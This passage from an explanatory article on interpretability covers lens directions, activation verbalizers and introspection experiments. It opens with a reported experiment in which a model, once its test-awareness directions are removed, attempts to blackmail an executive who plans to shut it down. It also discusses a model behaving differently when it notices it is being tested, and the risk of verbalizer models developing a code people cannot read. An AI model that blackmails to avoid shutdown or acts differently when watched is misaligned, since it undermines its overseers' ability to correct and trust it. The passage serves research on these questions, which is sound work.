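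Gurnee and colleagues tested the same question by removing the lens directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5, in a scenario that tempts it to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model then remarked on being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Nanda objects that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to *write* such words in its reasoning, and that this alone could change its decision. Repeating the experiment with runs in which the model has to act without writing any reasoning first could separate the two effects.

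### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Verbalizers invent details at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a false claim that the text referred to a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

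This can happen because the training rewards the pair of models for rebuilding the activation and never checks whether the description is true. If the verbalizer names the same king for every text about the Joseon dynasty, the reconstructor will learn to treat the king's name as a sign for the dynasty, and the reconstruction will be good even when the text mentions no king. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim related to the topic damaged it more than deleting an unrelated one.

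The two models could in principle develop a code that people can't understand. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so this doesn't seem to have happened yet.

A description can also score high while omitting something that affects the model's conclusions. The J-space component held at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, yet swapping it changed the model's conclusions. A description could leave out that whole component and still score 0.9, because the score measures only the share of variance the description captures.

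The worst problem for testing concepts is that the verbalizer is a capable language model with its own knowledge of animals. If an activation encodes only "whale", the verbalizer may write "a whale, a large marine mammal". The word "mammal" would then come from the verbalizer, just as a flexible probe can learn a category that the tested model doesn't represent.

### Asking the model itself

The simplest way to get words is to ask the model about its own state. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, judge such reports by four criteria from earlier work by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic:

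- *Accuracy*: the report is true of the internal state.
- *Grounding*: the report depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- *Internality*: the information reaches the report inside the model, not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state, instead of the state simply pushing out the matching word.

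Zou and colleagues showed models ten labelled words and added a concept's direction to the activation at one of them, or at none, without changing the text. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". Only its first output token counted, so it couldn't use its own writing as a clue. Guessing among the positions gives 10% accuracy.

| Model | Altered position named correctly | "None" when nothing was altered |
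|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random directions of the same size gave results below chance, so the models don't just react to the size of a disturbance. The researchers also found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position. Redirecting these heads to another word usually changed the answer to that word's position, which is good evidence of grounding. But the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so typical concepts would do worse. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama also reported a change in 87% of the trials that had none.

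Locating an alteration is also a much weaker ability than describing it. Zou and colleagues cite an argument by Singh and colleagues that such results are consistent with generic anomaly detection, in which a model notices that something is odd without knowing what. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that a model can identify the content of an alteration. They added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the user's prompt, and Sonnet named the right word in most trials when asked about an implanted thought. This shows only that a model can report a state that researchers have implanted.

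Reports about ordinary states look less specific. When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions, Sonnet's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of a person opening a long-awaited letter. The effect was therefore not specific to the model's accounts of itself. Dehaene and Naccache mention an earlier finding that a model's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it gets the result. Asking about a state can also create it. For example, the count of characters entered the J-space only after someone asked for it.

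### How to check a verbal reading

Sakata and colleagues' learned map placed Llama's "dolphin" among the fish, but the error may have come from the map. The J-lens gives a second reading without labelled animals. One would look for "mammal" and "fish" in the middle layers at the word "dolphin", then do the same for bats, trout and fur coats. If "mammal" also came up for the coats, that would only hint that the concept isn't crisp, because the lens shows words the model is disposed to output, and texts about fur mention mammals too. For French sentences, one should look for the English word as well as the French one, because when Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English "big", and swapping it for "long" changed the Chinese answer.

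The next step is to replace "mammal" with "fish" at the word "dolphin" and ask questions whose answers contain neither word, such as whether the animal has lungs or gills and whether it nurses its young. If both answers change, the model probably uses one category for both. As in Nanda's comparison, the tester should also replace "lungs" with "gills" directly at the same layers. If that works at equally early layers, the direction for "mammal" may have changed the answers only because it contained part of them. If the lens shows neither category, the tester has learned very little and should go back to a probe.

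A test of a verbalizer has to show whether its descriptions come from the activation or are guesses. One could fine-tune a copy of a model on texts that describe an obscure sea mammal as a fish, then apply a verbalizer trained on the original model to the copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, from informal use, that verbalizers transfer well between versions of a model. The original's weights favour "mammal", so if the verbalizer describes the animal as a fish and the text at hand doesn't, that information must have come from the activation. If it describes the animal as a mammal, it could be guessing, or the copy could have learned to answer "fish" without changing its representation of the animal. To help tell which, one could swap the animal's category inside the copy and ask the copy about lungs and gills.
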